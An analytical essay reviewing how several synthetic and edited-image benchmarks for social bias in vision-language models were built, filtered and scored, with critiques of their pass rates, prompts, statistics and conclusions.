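Set size doesn't fully explain the pass rates, however. The similarity filter passed 7.0% of the 10-image sets for physical description and gender, and 12.6% of the 12-image sets for race and gender. If only size mattered, the smaller sets would have passed more often. If images passed independently, these rates would imply a pass rate per image of about 77% for physical description and gender, and 84% for race and gender. Physical descriptors seem to be harder for Stable Diffusion to draw, or for CLIP to match with a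 caption. The shared attention maps may contribute, because they keep the outline of the body fixed when "obese" or "skinny" should change it.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. If each image had an independent 77% chance of passing the similarity filter, only about 35 of the 104,000 physical-race sets would have passed, but 958 did. This is probably because failures cluster. The images in a set start from the same noise and share a layout, so if one comes out well, the others probably will too. A less likely reason is that captions combining a physical descriptor with race are easier to depict than those combining one with gender. Larger sets do survive less often, as the simple formula predicts, but the formula exaggerates how quickly survival falls.

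Making 100 attempts compensates for low survival. With a 0.8% survival rate, 100 attempts have a 55% chance of producing at least one complete set, and with a 7.6% rate success is almost certain. These figures assume that all occupations are equally difficult, but they differ. Howard and colleagues generated about 13 images for each image they kept in the race-gender sets, 21 in the physical-gender sets and 124 in the physical-race sets.

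The work ran on an Intel cluster with up to 256 Gaudi-2 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. If all 256 had shared the work evenly, each would have generated about 21,000 images. Adding occupations increases the work proportionally, but adding groups increases it faster because larger sets also fail more often.

### Smaller sets and repairs

Matching fewer images at a time can reduce the losses. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used pairs in *GenderBias-VL*. They generated a picture of a worker with Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of the generator, then edited it with InstructPix2Pix, using an instruction such as "turn her into a male". They made 100 starting images for each combination of occupation and gender. They discarded unsafe images, images without exactly one person, and pairs in which CLIP did not detect the intended gender in both pictures.

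Xiao and colleagues capped the benchmark at 20 pairs for each combination of occupation and gender. With 177 occupations and two genders, the maximum was 7,080 pairs. They ended up with 5,924, or 84% of the maximum, and had enough images for most combinations. Because the combinations cover only occupation and gender, the benchmark can't be used to detect bias involving race or age.

For CMSC, Cheng and colleagues fixed gender and age before generating a base image, and used Prompt-to-Prompt only to vary race. Each matched group therefore has seven images instead of 28. If each image had a 90% chance of passing the filters, all seven would pass 48% of the time, while all 28 would pass 5% of the time. But a man and a woman in CMSC don't come from the same matched scene, so comparisons by gender or age are open to some of the confounds found in balanced sets of photographs.

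A team can also regenerate only the failed images instead of discarding the whole set. Cultural Counterfactuals gave failed images up to 25 new attempts in each of several rounds, which according to Thoughtworks preserved over 98% of the data. If each image passes 90% of the time, completing a set of 30 requires generating about 33 images on average when failures are redone separately, and about 700 when any failure means discarding the set. The steep losses in SocialCounterfactuals therefore come partly from how it handled failures, and a different procedure could avoid many of them.

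### The errors that remain

Howard and colleagues checked 1,200 race-gender images by hand, 100 for each combination, before applying the detectability filter. They judged 90.8% to show the right occupation, race and gender. In 5.2% they couldn't tell the person's gender, usually because the person was facing away. Stable Diffusion failed to produce a woman in 2.2% of the images and a man in 0.8%, and in the remaining 1.0% the person was out of frame or out of focus. They found no errors in race.

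The gender errors were uneven. The table shows how many of the 100 images for each combination failed to show the intended gender.

| Race in the caption | Failed to show a woman | Failed to show a man |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 4 |
| Black | 4 | 2 |
| Indian | 1 | 1 |
| Asian | 2 | 1 |
| Middle Eastern | 12 | 0 |
| Latino | 5 | 2 |

With only 100 images per combination, a gap between two and four means little, but the gap between 12 and zero for Middle Eastern people is hard to attribute to chance. Without further filtering, a benchmark would contain fewer Middle Eastern women than its labels indicate, and a model that correctly identified a man in the mislabeled images would appear to be wrong.

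Howard and colleagues report that the detectability filter raised accuracy from 90.8% to 97.5%, the average of 99% for men and 96% for women. The figures for men and women are identical to those in their earlier paper, which tested how often CLIP correctly labelled a person male or female. That test covered 1,138 images, the number left from the 1,200 after removing those with unclear gender. The 97.5% therefore seems to describe CLIP's reliability on images where a human could see the person's gender, and to leave out the most common fault, unclear gender.

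The filter may well remove many of the unclear images too, since CLIP must classify all 12 images in a set as intended. But the 97.5% figure was not measured directly on the finished dataset. The check also covered only race and gender, while 44% of the final images come from sets with physical descriptors. Even at 97.5%, about a quarter of the 12-image sets would contain at least one faulty image if errors were independent.

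CLIP's mistakes also remove good sets. In the same test, it recognised 95% of the men and 99% of the women. If these errors were independent, a flawless set of six men and six women would pass the gender requirement only 69% of the time. Much of the 39% loss of race-gender sets could therefore come from CLIP misclassifying good pictures.

CLIP, which does the filtering, is also one of the models the dataset is meant to test. If it has trouble recognising women in a certain job, the filter will tend to remove the sets that would have exposed the problem. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may introduce bias from CLIP, but they respond that filtering improved accuracy and that other models became less biased after training on the images. Both points suggest that the remaining images are useful, but they don't show that the discarded sets were a random sample.

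Some of the original occupations, including midwife and maid, are missing from the final dataset. In the sample that Howard and colleagues examined, Stable Diffusion failed to draw a man of any race in either of these two occupations. As with VisoGender, occupations with the strongest gender associations are the most likely to be missing.

Fewer occupations were lost than the fall from 260 to 158 suggests. The earlier paper's full list of 261 occupations, merged from four older lists, has only about 180 different entries. "Electrician" and "butcher" each appear three times. Howard and colleagues drew on the same four lists for SocialCounterfactuals, so most of the 102 missing occupations are probably duplicates. About 25 distinct titles did drop out, including nanny, social worker and politician.

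The 158 occupations that remain are not all visually distinct. Howard and colleagues noticed that accountants, bankers, economists, attorneys, mathematicians and web developers all looked like similar people in formal clothes. Paediatricians and audiologists looked like generic doctors. They argue that this should have little effect on their bias scores, because they score each occupation separately. That is reasonable when a model ranks pictures of accountants only against each other. The similarity is a bigger problem when a model has to name the occupation, since a wrong answer may only mean that the picture doesn't show what the person does. For that test, SocialCounterfactuals covers fewer than 158 usable concepts.

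## Why occupation dominates, and how one dataset added other concepts

Occupations are easier to photograph than most other things people hold stereotypes about. Nurses wear scrubs and carpenters carry saws, but a kind person doesn't look any particular way. Researchers also chose occupations because governments publish statistics on who does which job, and earlier tests of language models provided ready-made lists. Visibility seems to have mattered most, because the difficulty of showing personality traits in images kept a team with ample computing power from adding them.

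### Which labels people can picture

Some of the best evidence on visibility comes from ImageNet, a vast set of labelled photographs that shaped modern computer vision. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, examined its 2,832 categories of people. They marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive, then asked crowd workers how easily each of the other 1,239 brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median score was 2.60. Only 158 categories reached 4, the level below which they advised against using a category to train models. (It is a coincidence that SocialCounterfactuals also ended up with 158 occupations.)

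Cashiers scored 4.20 and rock stars 4.86, compared with 2.64 for job candidates and 1.20 for hobbyists. Beekeepers, basketball players and trumpeters, who all have distinctive equipment, passed. Epidemiologists, demographers and piano makers failed, although these are also job titles.

A high score doesn't always mean that a photograph can show the concept. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although the only visible sign that someone is a daughter is that she is female. Yang and colleagues suggest that people who have a daughter can easily picture one when they read the word. The same may be true of personality. Most people can imagine a pleasant person, but it is harder to say what in a photograph would distinguish that person from an unpleasant one in a good mood.

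Pictures can also seem to show a concept that isn't visible. Search engines return the most distinctive images, so a search for Bahamians may bring up people in traditional costume. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it was more accurate on those that people could easily picture (63.8%) than on the rest (53.0%). Yet it reached 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), because those pictures were full of old artefacts and some didn't show a person at all. High accuracy on a label is therefore poor evidence that a picture can show what the label means.

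### Statistics and ready-made lists

Occupations have a further advantage in text because a job title identifies a person without revealing their gender. In one Winogender sentence, a paramedic gave CPR to a passenger even though "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late, with the pronoun referring to the paramedic. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote such sentences for 60 occupations in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), focusing on occupations because US employment statistics were available for comparison.

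The statistics made it possible to check whether a system reflects the gender imbalance in the labour market or exaggerates it. Women were 38.5% of US managers, but in a large collection of web news, only 5.18% of mentions of managers were female. The three systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested predicted no female managers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a similar test, WinoBias, around 40 occupations, ranging from carpenter (2% women) to secretary (95%). The percentages determine which sentences count as stereotypical, so in this test salesperson (48% women) is a male occupation and editor (52%) is a female one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes WinoBias as a foundational benchmark.

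Researchers then used these lists for images. Rudinger and colleagues had taken 57 of their 60 occupations from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who had studied biases in word statistics. *VisoGender* started from the same 60 and compared the models' biases with US labour statistics. It dropped occupations with too few photographs and some whose captions sounded wrong, such as one about a plumber and "their" houseowner.

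Neither the labour statistics nor the lists of occupations explain why image datasets stayed with occupations. A fair model should treat matched pictures alike whatever the labour market looks like, so the statistics help to interpret a bias but aren't needed to find one. Governments also publish such statistics on education, by sex, race and age. Researchers had lists of other concepts too. Howard and colleagues took 63 personality traits from Naik and Nushi, the same source as one of their four lists of occupations.

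### What Stable Diffusion failed to draw

Howard and colleagues put the traits into captions such as "A helpful white man" and "A helpful black woman". After looking through the results, they concluded that Stable Diffusion depicted the traits poorly, and that this also worsened its depictions of race and gender. They left all 63 traits out of SocialCounterfactuals.

Cost was probably not the obstacle. At the rate they used for occupations, 63 traits would have required about 1.3 million images on top of the 5.4 million they generated anyway.

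The damage to how pictures showed race and gender may have mattered more than the vagueness of the traits. Howard and colleagues kept the office jobs whose pictures all looked alike but showed the intended race and gender. The only automatic check on the occupation was a loose comparison between each picture and its whole caption, so a picture of an economist could pass even if the job was unrecognisable.

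The trial with personality traits used one generator and very short captions, and Howard and colleagues judged the results by eye without giving a failure rate. It therefore doesn't show that pictures can't convey personality, and some of the 63 traits may have produced images good enough to keep.

They also tried religion, as a demographic group rather than a social concept, with the terms Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and agnostic. Several terms, including Christian, atheist and agnostic, consistently produced nearly identical images. This is arguably not a mistake, since a Christian need not look different from an atheist.

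Where Stable Diffusion's pictures of different religions did differ, they differed mainly in race. A model's output for the "Muslim" pictures could therefore be due to race, and it would be impossible to test for intersectional bias, which requires varying race and religion separately. Howard and colleagues dropped religion too, and a later team showed it through the surroundings instead. Yang and colleagues had already reached a similar view of photographs. They listed eleven attributes that US anti-discrimination laws protect, including religion, disability and sexual orientation, and considered only colour, gender and age possible to picture.

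Even the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals sometimes changed with the demographic group. Captions with "football player" produced images of American football for White, Black and Latino people, but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. Pensioners typically looked elderly, which is a problem when the caption specifies a young one.

### From one word to a full description

For CMSC, Cheng and colleagues described each concept instead of just naming it. They drew their 18 concepts from research on stereotypes, including a study of whether people associate boys with weapons and girls with kitchenware. Besides the five personality concepts, the dataset has six for responsibility (tool user, weapon user, career, family, chef working, and earning money) and seven for education (middle school, high school, university, good student, bad student, science, and arts).

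Every concept has a prompt with blanks for race, gender and age. The prompt for "pleasant" describes a person with a friendly smile and a relaxed posture, to give the image generator specific features to depict. To add variety, Cheng and colleagues removed some of the descriptive sentences and reworded others using GPT-4o, a language model.

For the test set, Stable Diffusion XL generated 100 images of each concept for each of the four combinations of gender and age, or 7,200 images. Making a version of each image for all seven races brought the total to 50,400 across the 28 combinations of gender, age and race.

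They first filtered these with CLIP, removing images that matched their prompts poorly. A panel of three experts then voted to remove low-quality and unsafe images. If the images for one group were poor, the whole set was removed. To keep the dataset balanced, they also removed surplus images of the concepts and groups that the generator rendered well. The 12,019 test images that remained are about 24% of those generated, and would make exactly 1,717 sets of seven.

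A similar process produced 48,134 training images. If it kept the same share of candidates, the whole dataset required about 250,000 candidate images, a twentieth of the number generated for SocialCounterfactuals. Adding new kinds of concept therefore didn't require an unusually large effort.

SocialCounterfactuals kept only 3% of its candidates. Smaller sets and a newer generator probably explain part of the difference, but the filters for CMSC may also have been more lenient, and Cheng and colleagues don't give their CLIP threshold. They report that CMSC's images are slightly closer to real photographs. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, CMSC scored 24.35 and SocialCounterfactuals 27.17, where lower is better. However, a realistic image may still fail to convey the intended concept, as when a picture meant to show a pleasant man shows only that he is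 smiling.

### Which prompts made the pictures?

The prompts in the 2024 first version of Cheng and colleagues' paper differ considerably from those in the supplement to their 2025 conference paper.

| Concept | 2024 prompt | 2025 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Friendly smile, relaxed posture, sunny park | Warm eyes, open body language, soft lighting |
| Unpleasant | Scowl, crossed arms, dimly lit room | Signs of discord, from exaggerated politeness to open tension |
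| Good student | Glasses, neat clothes, a desk with books and a laptop | Learning through "culturally situated practices", in anything from a high-tech lab to an improvised space |
| Bad student | Rebellious look, cluttered room with graffiti or posters | Complex learning circumstances, relaxed and uninterested in studying |
| University (old) | Worn clothes, calloused hands, education limited to middle school | Worn clothes, calloused hands, no mention of education |
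| Weapon user | Handgun or rifle, dimly lit alley | The same |

The 2024 prompts rely on crude stereotypes, such as glasses for a good student and graffiti for a bad one. The 2025 prompts mostly avoid these, but they contain much less for the generator to draw. It isn't clear what a culturally situated practice looks like, and exaggerated politeness might look the same as ordinary politeness in a photograph.

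The images were probably generated from prompts close to the 2024 ones, because both versions of the paper give the same numbers of images, the same realism scores and, to four decimal places, the same bias scores for models before debiasing. New prompts would have produced new images and almost certainly different scores. The main text of the conference paper also still uses the smile and the relaxed posture as its example for "pleasant".

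The prompt for older people with a university education looks like a copying error. The 2024 version has the same description as the middle school prompt, including the sentence that limits the person's education to that level. The 2025 version drops that sentence but keeps the worn clothes and calloused hands. If Cheng and colleagues used either prompt as printed, their older university graduates look like manual labourers, and a model that answered "middle school" would be marked wrong for a sensible reading of the picture.

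More generally, the school labels change meaning with age. A young person labelled "middle school" is a 14-year-old in a classroom, while an old person with the same label is someone in their sixties whose schooling ended there. A difference in how a model treats the two is therefore weak evidence of age bias.

Gender has a smaller problem of this kind. Four of the 2025 prompts, for career, family, earning money and science, contain "his" or "him" regardless of the person's gender. A prompt for a woman at her desk therefore describes a laptop and documents "around him". The filters may have removed the pictures in which this produced a man, but the wording could still have made good pictures of women rarer for those concepts.

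### What a viewer could check

Several of CMSC's concepts are easy to see because they are close to occupations. The tool users hold a wrench or a hammer in a workshop, the scientists wear lab coats, and the chefs wear chefs' clothes, though they cook in a home kitchen. "Career" is a person in a suit at an office desk with a laptop and documents, and "earning money" is the same person in a home office. These concepts add less to the coverage of earlier datasets than a reader might expect from their names.

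The personality concepts are a more genuine addition, but they depend on visible proxies for invisible traits. A smile is at most weak evidence that someone is pleasant. Being a "good student" has hardly any visible signs, because grades don't affect a person's appearance. The label records what the prompt requested, and a viewer can't check it.

The nurse in a generated image isn't real, but real nurses do wear scrubs, so a viewer who sees scrubs and answers "nurse" is using evidence that works outside the dataset. Glasses are much weaker evidence of a student's marks. Using worn clothes and calloused hands to show a low level of education is worse, because it makes a class stereotype part of the definition. A model could become fairer about race on these images while learning that stereotype more firmly.

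One way to test the proxies would be to show people the pictures without labels and ask them to pick one of the five personality concepts. If most people chose "pleasant" for the pictures meant to show it, whatever the race of the person pictured, the label would at least match what people see. Cheng and colleagues describe no such test. They checked the pictures against the prompts, which included the intended answer. Asking people whether a picture shows a good student would be too lenient, since Yang and colleagues suspect that annotators tend to answer yes to questions of that form.

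### Why a smile may be good enough

A doubtful label does less harm in a bias test than in a test of accuracy. If seven pictures show the same smile and posture and differ only in the person's race, a model should call all of them pleasant or none. A consistent difference between races is a sign of bias even if smiling reveals nothing about character. Cheng and colleagues defend CMSC on similar grounds. They accept that the generator may link boxing gloves with belligerence, for example, but they want to remove only the links between a concept and a person's race, gender or age.

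Models also make these judgements from pictures. Cheng and colleagues asked four models to choose one concept from a list for each image, and the choices varied with the group shown. In their plot of LLaVA-13B's results before and after debiasing, the pairings that stand out include men with "earning money" and women with "good student". A set of occupations would miss such associations, which is a strong reason to prefer an imperfect picture of a trait to none.

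But the wording of the question weakens this evidence. The model is told to decide "based on the race, gender, and age of the face", so it has to stereotype to follow the instruction. The best response might be that a face can't show whether someone is a good student, but the model has to choose one of the listed concepts. The results show that models will make such judgements when told to, but they are weaker evidence of how models respond when a user asks a neutral question.

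The link between old people and belligerence in LLaVA-13B needs even more caution. Only the versions for different races are matched, although Cheng and colleagues state that the images for each concept vary only in race, age and gender. Stable Diffusion XL may therefore have drawn the older people with angrier faces.

The size of that result is also puzzling. The score, called Skew, is the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the pictures a model gives a label and its share of the pictures that really have that label. If half the belligerent pictures show old people, as they should in a balanced set, the ratio for old people can be at most 2. Their Skew can then be at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2, but Cheng and colleagues report 1.6. Either the belligerent pictures were far from balanced by age, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

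Spelling a concept out may also hide some bias, because a clear cue leaves a model less room to rely on the person's group. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in text when they compared how well systems resolved pronouns that fitted a job's gender stereotype and pronouns that went against it. A neural system's gap was 26.6 points when the answer depended on knowledge of the world, and 13.5 when the grammar also indicated the answer. A rule-based system showed the same pattern (39.2 and 21.3), but a third system showed the reverse (10.6 and 15.7).

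If pictures work similarly, a broad smile could lead a mildly biased model to call people of every race pleasant. A neutral expression would make the bias easier to detect, but then nothing in the picture would justify the label "pleasant".

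## Editing real photographs and placing people in real scenes

By 2026, image-editing software could change a person's apparent race or gender from a written instruction and leave most of the photograph unchanged. Researchers could therefore build matched sets from real photographs. They start with one photograph, generate a version for each group, check the results, and redo any that fail.

Every version starts from the same photograph, so a team can redo a bad version without changing the others. With Prompt-to-Prompt, regenerating one image from new noise would have produced a different room.

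Editing also avoids the limit that kept VisoGender small, which was the number of photographs available for the rarest combination of occupation and gender. A team that finds eight good photographs of male plumbers and none of female plumbers can edit those eight to show women.

### A forerunner with generated scenes

*They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the person and kept the scene before instruction-following editors were good enough to do this. A language model wrote about 8,300 captions for roughly 270 professions, without mentioning race or gender, and an image generator drew three scenes for each caption. Another model marked the face, hair, arms and legs in each scene. An inpainting model, which fills in a marked area of a picture, then drew four different people there. This gave about 100,000 images in which the person changed but the clothing and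 setting, such as a doctor's white coat and consulting room, stayed the same.

The scenes were synthetic too. The purpose was to retrain CLIP, so each scene got four people with randomly chosen features. This is enough for training but doesn't allow a comparison of every group in the same scene. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the image model's output sometimes didn't match its instructions, but the published algorithm has no step for rejecting failures.

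They also give a reason for choosing professions that is unrelated to what a picture can show. A search engine can handle "stupid person" by dropping the insult, they argue, but "pilot" contains no insult to drop. This argument is fair for insults, but it doesn't cover neutral or favourable words. A search for "good student" or "compassionate person" could return a skewed set of faces just as easily as a search for "pilot".

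### FOCUS: ten faces for each photograph

For FOCUS, Chen and colleagues hand-picked eight real photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). They then used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit the face in each photograph to show a man and a woman of each of five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). Changing only the name of the group each time, they instructed the model to keep the background, clothes, body, pose, expression and approximate age, and to change hair or accessories only where the new face would otherwise look wrong.

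GPT-4o's race and gender labels for the people in a sample of the 480 edited images matched the intended labels 97.9% of the time. Editors can also make small unrequested changes, such as slightly altering a person's expression.

Chen and colleagues asked three kinds of question of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek often gave the same multiple-choice answer whatever the picture, so its results are not very informative.

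In the forced-choice task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose which person looked richer, which looked better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Ten versions make 45 pairs, so 48 photographs give 2,160 comparisons per question. The model saw each pair in both orders, and a comparison counted only if it chose the same person both times. About 19% of comparisons dropped out, mostly because the model refused to answer. For the question about directions, 35% dropped out.

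The table shows how one-sided the choices were. The measure is the share of choices that went to the favoured group in each pairing of groups, such as Black women and White men, averaged over all 45 pairings.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfort approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

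A model that chose at random would score about 56% or 57%, because with at most 48 comparisons per pairing, some results would be lopsided by chance. The income scores are far higher. Models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the more approachable. On income, White men often won and Black women often lost to nearly every other group.

The forced-choice format inflates these numbers. A model that rates a man only slightly more likely than a woman to earn more will pick the man every time, and so score the same as a model with a much stronger bias. The instructions also told the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes, so a model that has learned the stereotypes and follows instructions should give these answers. The results are good evidence that the models have learned which faces people associate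 with money, but weaker evidence that they would act on those associations.

In the multiple-choice task, which is closer to an ordinary question, the model was shown one picture and chose a salary bracket, from under $20,000 to over $100,000, or a level of education, from secondary school to a doctorate. Chen and colleagues report that men got higher salary brackets than women, with the largest gap for GPT-5, and that people of most other races got lower brackets than White people. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, while Qwen favoured men.

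These gaps are less certain than the forced-choice results. To see how much the gaps depended on the particular photographs, Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled their source photographs and recalculated the gaps. The average gap between men and women was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the average race gap in four of eight. Leaving out any single photograph rarely changed the direction of a gap, but several of the gaps could still be close to zero.

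Chen and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of a group's answers with the overall distribution. It was clearly above zero in all eight combinations for both race and gender. But the divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical, so with a few dozen photographs it would almost always be above zero even for an unbiased model. A better test would be to shuffle the race or gender labels within each photograph's set and check whether the real divergence exceeds what the shuffled labels produce.

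### When the model also reads a biography

The third task is the most realistic. It prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary in dollars, based on a portrait and a short biography with names and pronouns neutralised. Each of the six occupations had 50 biographies and 80 portraits, giving 4,000 combinations per occupation and 24,000 in total.

Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, but the effect varied widely by model and occupation. Race had a statistically significant effect in all six occupations with Llama, for cooks, nurses and teachers with Gemini, and only for doctors with GPT-5. Gender had a significant effect for cooks with Llama, for cooks and lawyers with Gemini, and for no occupation with GPT-5. When Chen and colleagues pooled the occupations, only Llama's race effect remained significant, although GPT-5's came close. Some of the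 largest race gaps were for CEOs, but only Llama's was significant.

Pooling can hide real effects that point in opposite directions, as Chen and colleagues note. But the tests may also overstate certainty, because they treat each pairing of a biography with a photograph as a separate unit. Each occupation has only eight source photographs, and any quirk in an edited face is repeated across 50 biographies.

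GPT-5 therefore appears heavily biased on FOCUS when asked which of two people looks richer, but only slightly biased, if at all, when given a biography. The second result matters more to an employer who uses a model to suggest salaries.

### Does strict control require a small dataset?

Chen and colleagues write that FOCUS "prioritizes strict visual control for attribution, which necessarily limits coverage". Six occupations with eight photographs each can't represent working life, but "necessarily" seems too strong. Adding an occupation takes eight more photographs and 80 more edits, and the existing pictures don't have to change. As a check, they added software developer and construction labourer, with four photographs each, and again found gaps that varied with the model and the question.

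At eight photographs per occupation, covering all 158 occupations in SocialCounterfactuals would take 1,264 photographs and 12,640 edits. The number of photographs is less than twice what was found by hand for VisoGender. The work would be tedious, but it would not loosen the control over each picture.

A more serious concern is that the results may depend on the choice of editor. Chen and colleagues remade 120 of the images with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and asked three models the multiple-choice questions again. They then compared the direction of the gender gap for each occupation under the two editors. The directions agreed only half the time, as expected by chance, in three of the six combinations of model and question, and always agreed in two others.

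Chen and colleagues take the comparison as initial evidence that the patterns don't come from a single editor. The check is inconclusive, though, because with only two photographs per occupation it is hard to tell a real difference between editors from noise. If the choice of editor does affect the results, adding occupations won't help, and a careful team would need to make every set with at least two editors.

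### Cultural Counterfactuals: one person in several places

Cultural Counterfactuals keeps the person and changes the scene, the reverse of FOCUS, so it can cover groups that can't be identified from a face. Phillip Howard, who was lead author on SocialCounterfactuals, made it with Xin Su and Kathleen Fraser. SocialCounterfactuals left out religion, but Cultural Counterfactuals shows it through a place of worship. It shows nationality through a country's surroundings and income through housing.

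| Dimension | Settings | Matched sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Shinto, Hindu, Buddhist | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | France, Germany, Morocco, South Africa, Brazil, USA, China, India | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | Low, middle, high | 2,499 | 7,497 |
| All | 17 | 10,331 | 59,827 |

Every set is complete, since the number of images in each row equals the number of sets times the number of settings. Atheists and agnostics are missing, presumably because they have no place of worship to use as a background.

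Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy behind the project, reports that the researchers took photographs of places, without people, from three existing datasets that had labels for religion, nationality or income. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate images of 7,200 people, 50 for each of 144 descriptions combining race, age and gender. They then placed an image of a person beside a photograph of a place and used an editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to combine the two into one picture of the person in that place.

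The researchers then ran two automatic checks. The first used CLIP to confirm that the result still resembled both the person and the place. The second tested whether the setting was still recognizable, since a person placed in front of a temple may hide it. The researchers cut the person out of the finished picture and asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model, to name the setting from what was left. If they had left the person in, the model might have answered "Hindu" because the person looked Indian, and a picture with no visible temple would have passed.

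When a picture failed, they retried it up to 25 times with different random seeds and settings. If it still failed, they swapped in another photograph of the same kind of place and tried up to 25 more times. They could swap the photograph up to four times, for a maximum of 125 attempts per picture.

Repeated attempts are enough to explain how over 98% of the data could survive. Suppose the editor gets a difficult picture right only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 72% with 25 independent attempts and 99.8% with 125. With 125 attempts per picture, a set of eight such pictures would be complete almost 99% of the time.

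Replacing photographs that don't work reduces variety because it favours places that are easy to recognise. A plain prayer room in an office block is as much a Muslim setting as a large mosque, but Qwen is less likely to name it correctly, so it is less likely to be included in the dataset. The retained pictures probably show the most obvious version of each religion, country and income level.

### What the settings changed

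The researchers collected more than nine million responses, about 150 per image, from five families of open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL3, LLaVA 1.6 and Molmo. They first checked whether each model could recognise the setting, since a model that can't tell a mosque from a church is unlikely to respond to them differently because of religion. Models recognised religion and nationality more easily than income. Qwen was among the better models, but the researchers had used a larger version of it to filter the images, which may have helped it.

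They also asked the models to recommend salaries and rents. For each person, they averaged the answers across all the settings in the set and measured how far the answer for each setting was above or below that average. If a model's recommended salary is lower for a young Black woman near a mosque than for the same woman near a church, her race, age and gender can't explain the gap. The setting changed the numbers, but its effects were inconsistent across models.

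Thoughtworks counts a model as unbiased only if its answer stays the same in every setting. This standard makes most sense for religion. Rents are lower in India than in the United States, and a flat in a poor district costs less than a villa, so a model that suggested the same rent everywhere would be wrong. Even the religious settings carry some information about location, because a Shinto shrine is very likely to be in Japan. A change in the suggested salary or rent is therefore ambiguous evidence of bias, especially for nationality and income.

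The results on toxic language are harder to explain away, since facts about rents don't justify describing someone more harshly because of the building behind them. The researchers compared how toxic a model's descriptions of the same person were in different settings, and looked mainly at the rare cases with the largest differences. Toxic responses were concentrated on particular religions and on low-income settings, and harmful assumptions got worse when race and religion were combined. Models also refused to answer much more often in some settings, which can make them look less toxic than they are.

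The dataset and CMSC each have about 60,000 images, but this dataset's 17 labels are social attributes. Its social concepts, such as salary or the words a model uses about someone, come from the questions.

### GeoBiaset: people who should make no difference

In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person in the foreground affects a model's guess about where a photograph was taken. They chose 329 photographs with known coordinates and nobody in the foreground, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. They then used FLUX.2, another image editor, to make 28 versions of each photograph, adding a person who varied by race (seven), gender (two) and clothing (unspecified or associated with the person's race). The faces came from adults in FairFace. There are 9,212 edited pictures, or 9,541 including the originals.

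A second model checked every edited picture for anything strange, such as a third arm or a missing person. If it found a problem, the editing model tried again, up to 100 times. All 9,212 pictures were included in the dataset. The process took about ten hours on one workstation graphics card, or roughly four seconds per picture, whereas SocialCounterfactuals had needed a large computing cluster.

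The check was also much easier to pass. Howard's team had required CLIP to detect the intended race and gender, while this check covered only obvious faults, such as the wrong number of limbs. An image meant to show a Middle Eastern man would have passed even if it showed a Latino man, as long as it had no obvious faults.

Niccoli and colleagues tested three specialised systems, GeoCLIP, Img2Loc and G3, and four general models. The table shows how often each system or model guessed within 2,500 kilometres of the right place, which is roughly the right continent.

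| Model | Original scene | With a person added | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 81.9% | 55.3% | 33% |
| Img2Loc | 70.3% | 37.5% | 47% |
| G3 | 81.6% | 47.8% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 64.7% | 51.5% | 20% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.0% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL | 79.3% | 65.3% | 18% |
| GLM-4.1V | 82.8% | 69.2% | 16% |

Three larger general models that they also tested lost between 16% and 22%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

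The table compares scenes with and without an added person, and it includes people whose group matches the region. The abstract, however, attributes the drop of 16% to 47% to people from a "demographically mismatched group". Some of the drop would happen whoever was added, because anyone in the foreground hides part of the view.

To measure the effect of blocking the view, Niccoli and colleagues covered the same area of the original photographs with a black patch. GeoCLIP's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.4%, so blocking the view accounts for 8.5 of the 26.6 points lost. The editor's changes to the background account for less than one point. The remaining 17.4 points come from the person being visible, about half of them from the face. This doesn't show that the person's race was responsible, since adding a person of any race could lower a model's accuracy.

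The locations that GeoCLIP wrongly guessed provide better evidence. Niccoli and colleagues assigned each race a list of countries, such as the countries of Africa for Black people. Among scenes that GeoCLIP had originally placed outside a race's list, they counted how often adding a person of that race moved the guess to a country on the list. This happened in 37.1% of cases for Black people and 16.5% for White people, with the other groups between 28% and 33%. The White list includes North America, Russia, Australia and much of Europe, so the low figure for White people can't be due to the list covering too small an area.

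However, this measure needs a further comparison. If adding an East Asian person also moved many guesses to Africa, part of the 37.1% would be ordinary confusion. Counting how often guesses land in Africa for each of the seven races, in the same scenes, would separate this confusion from the effect of race, and the dataset already contains the pictures needed.

Two other results are evidence that race plays a role. Blurring the faces raised GeoCLIP's continent-level accuracy by about 8 to 12 points for every group except White people, for whom it rose by 1.7. Accuracy fell by another 15.5 points when a Black person wore clothes from the list for that group, which ranged from a dashiki to a suit and tie, but the clothes made almost no difference for Middle Eastern people.

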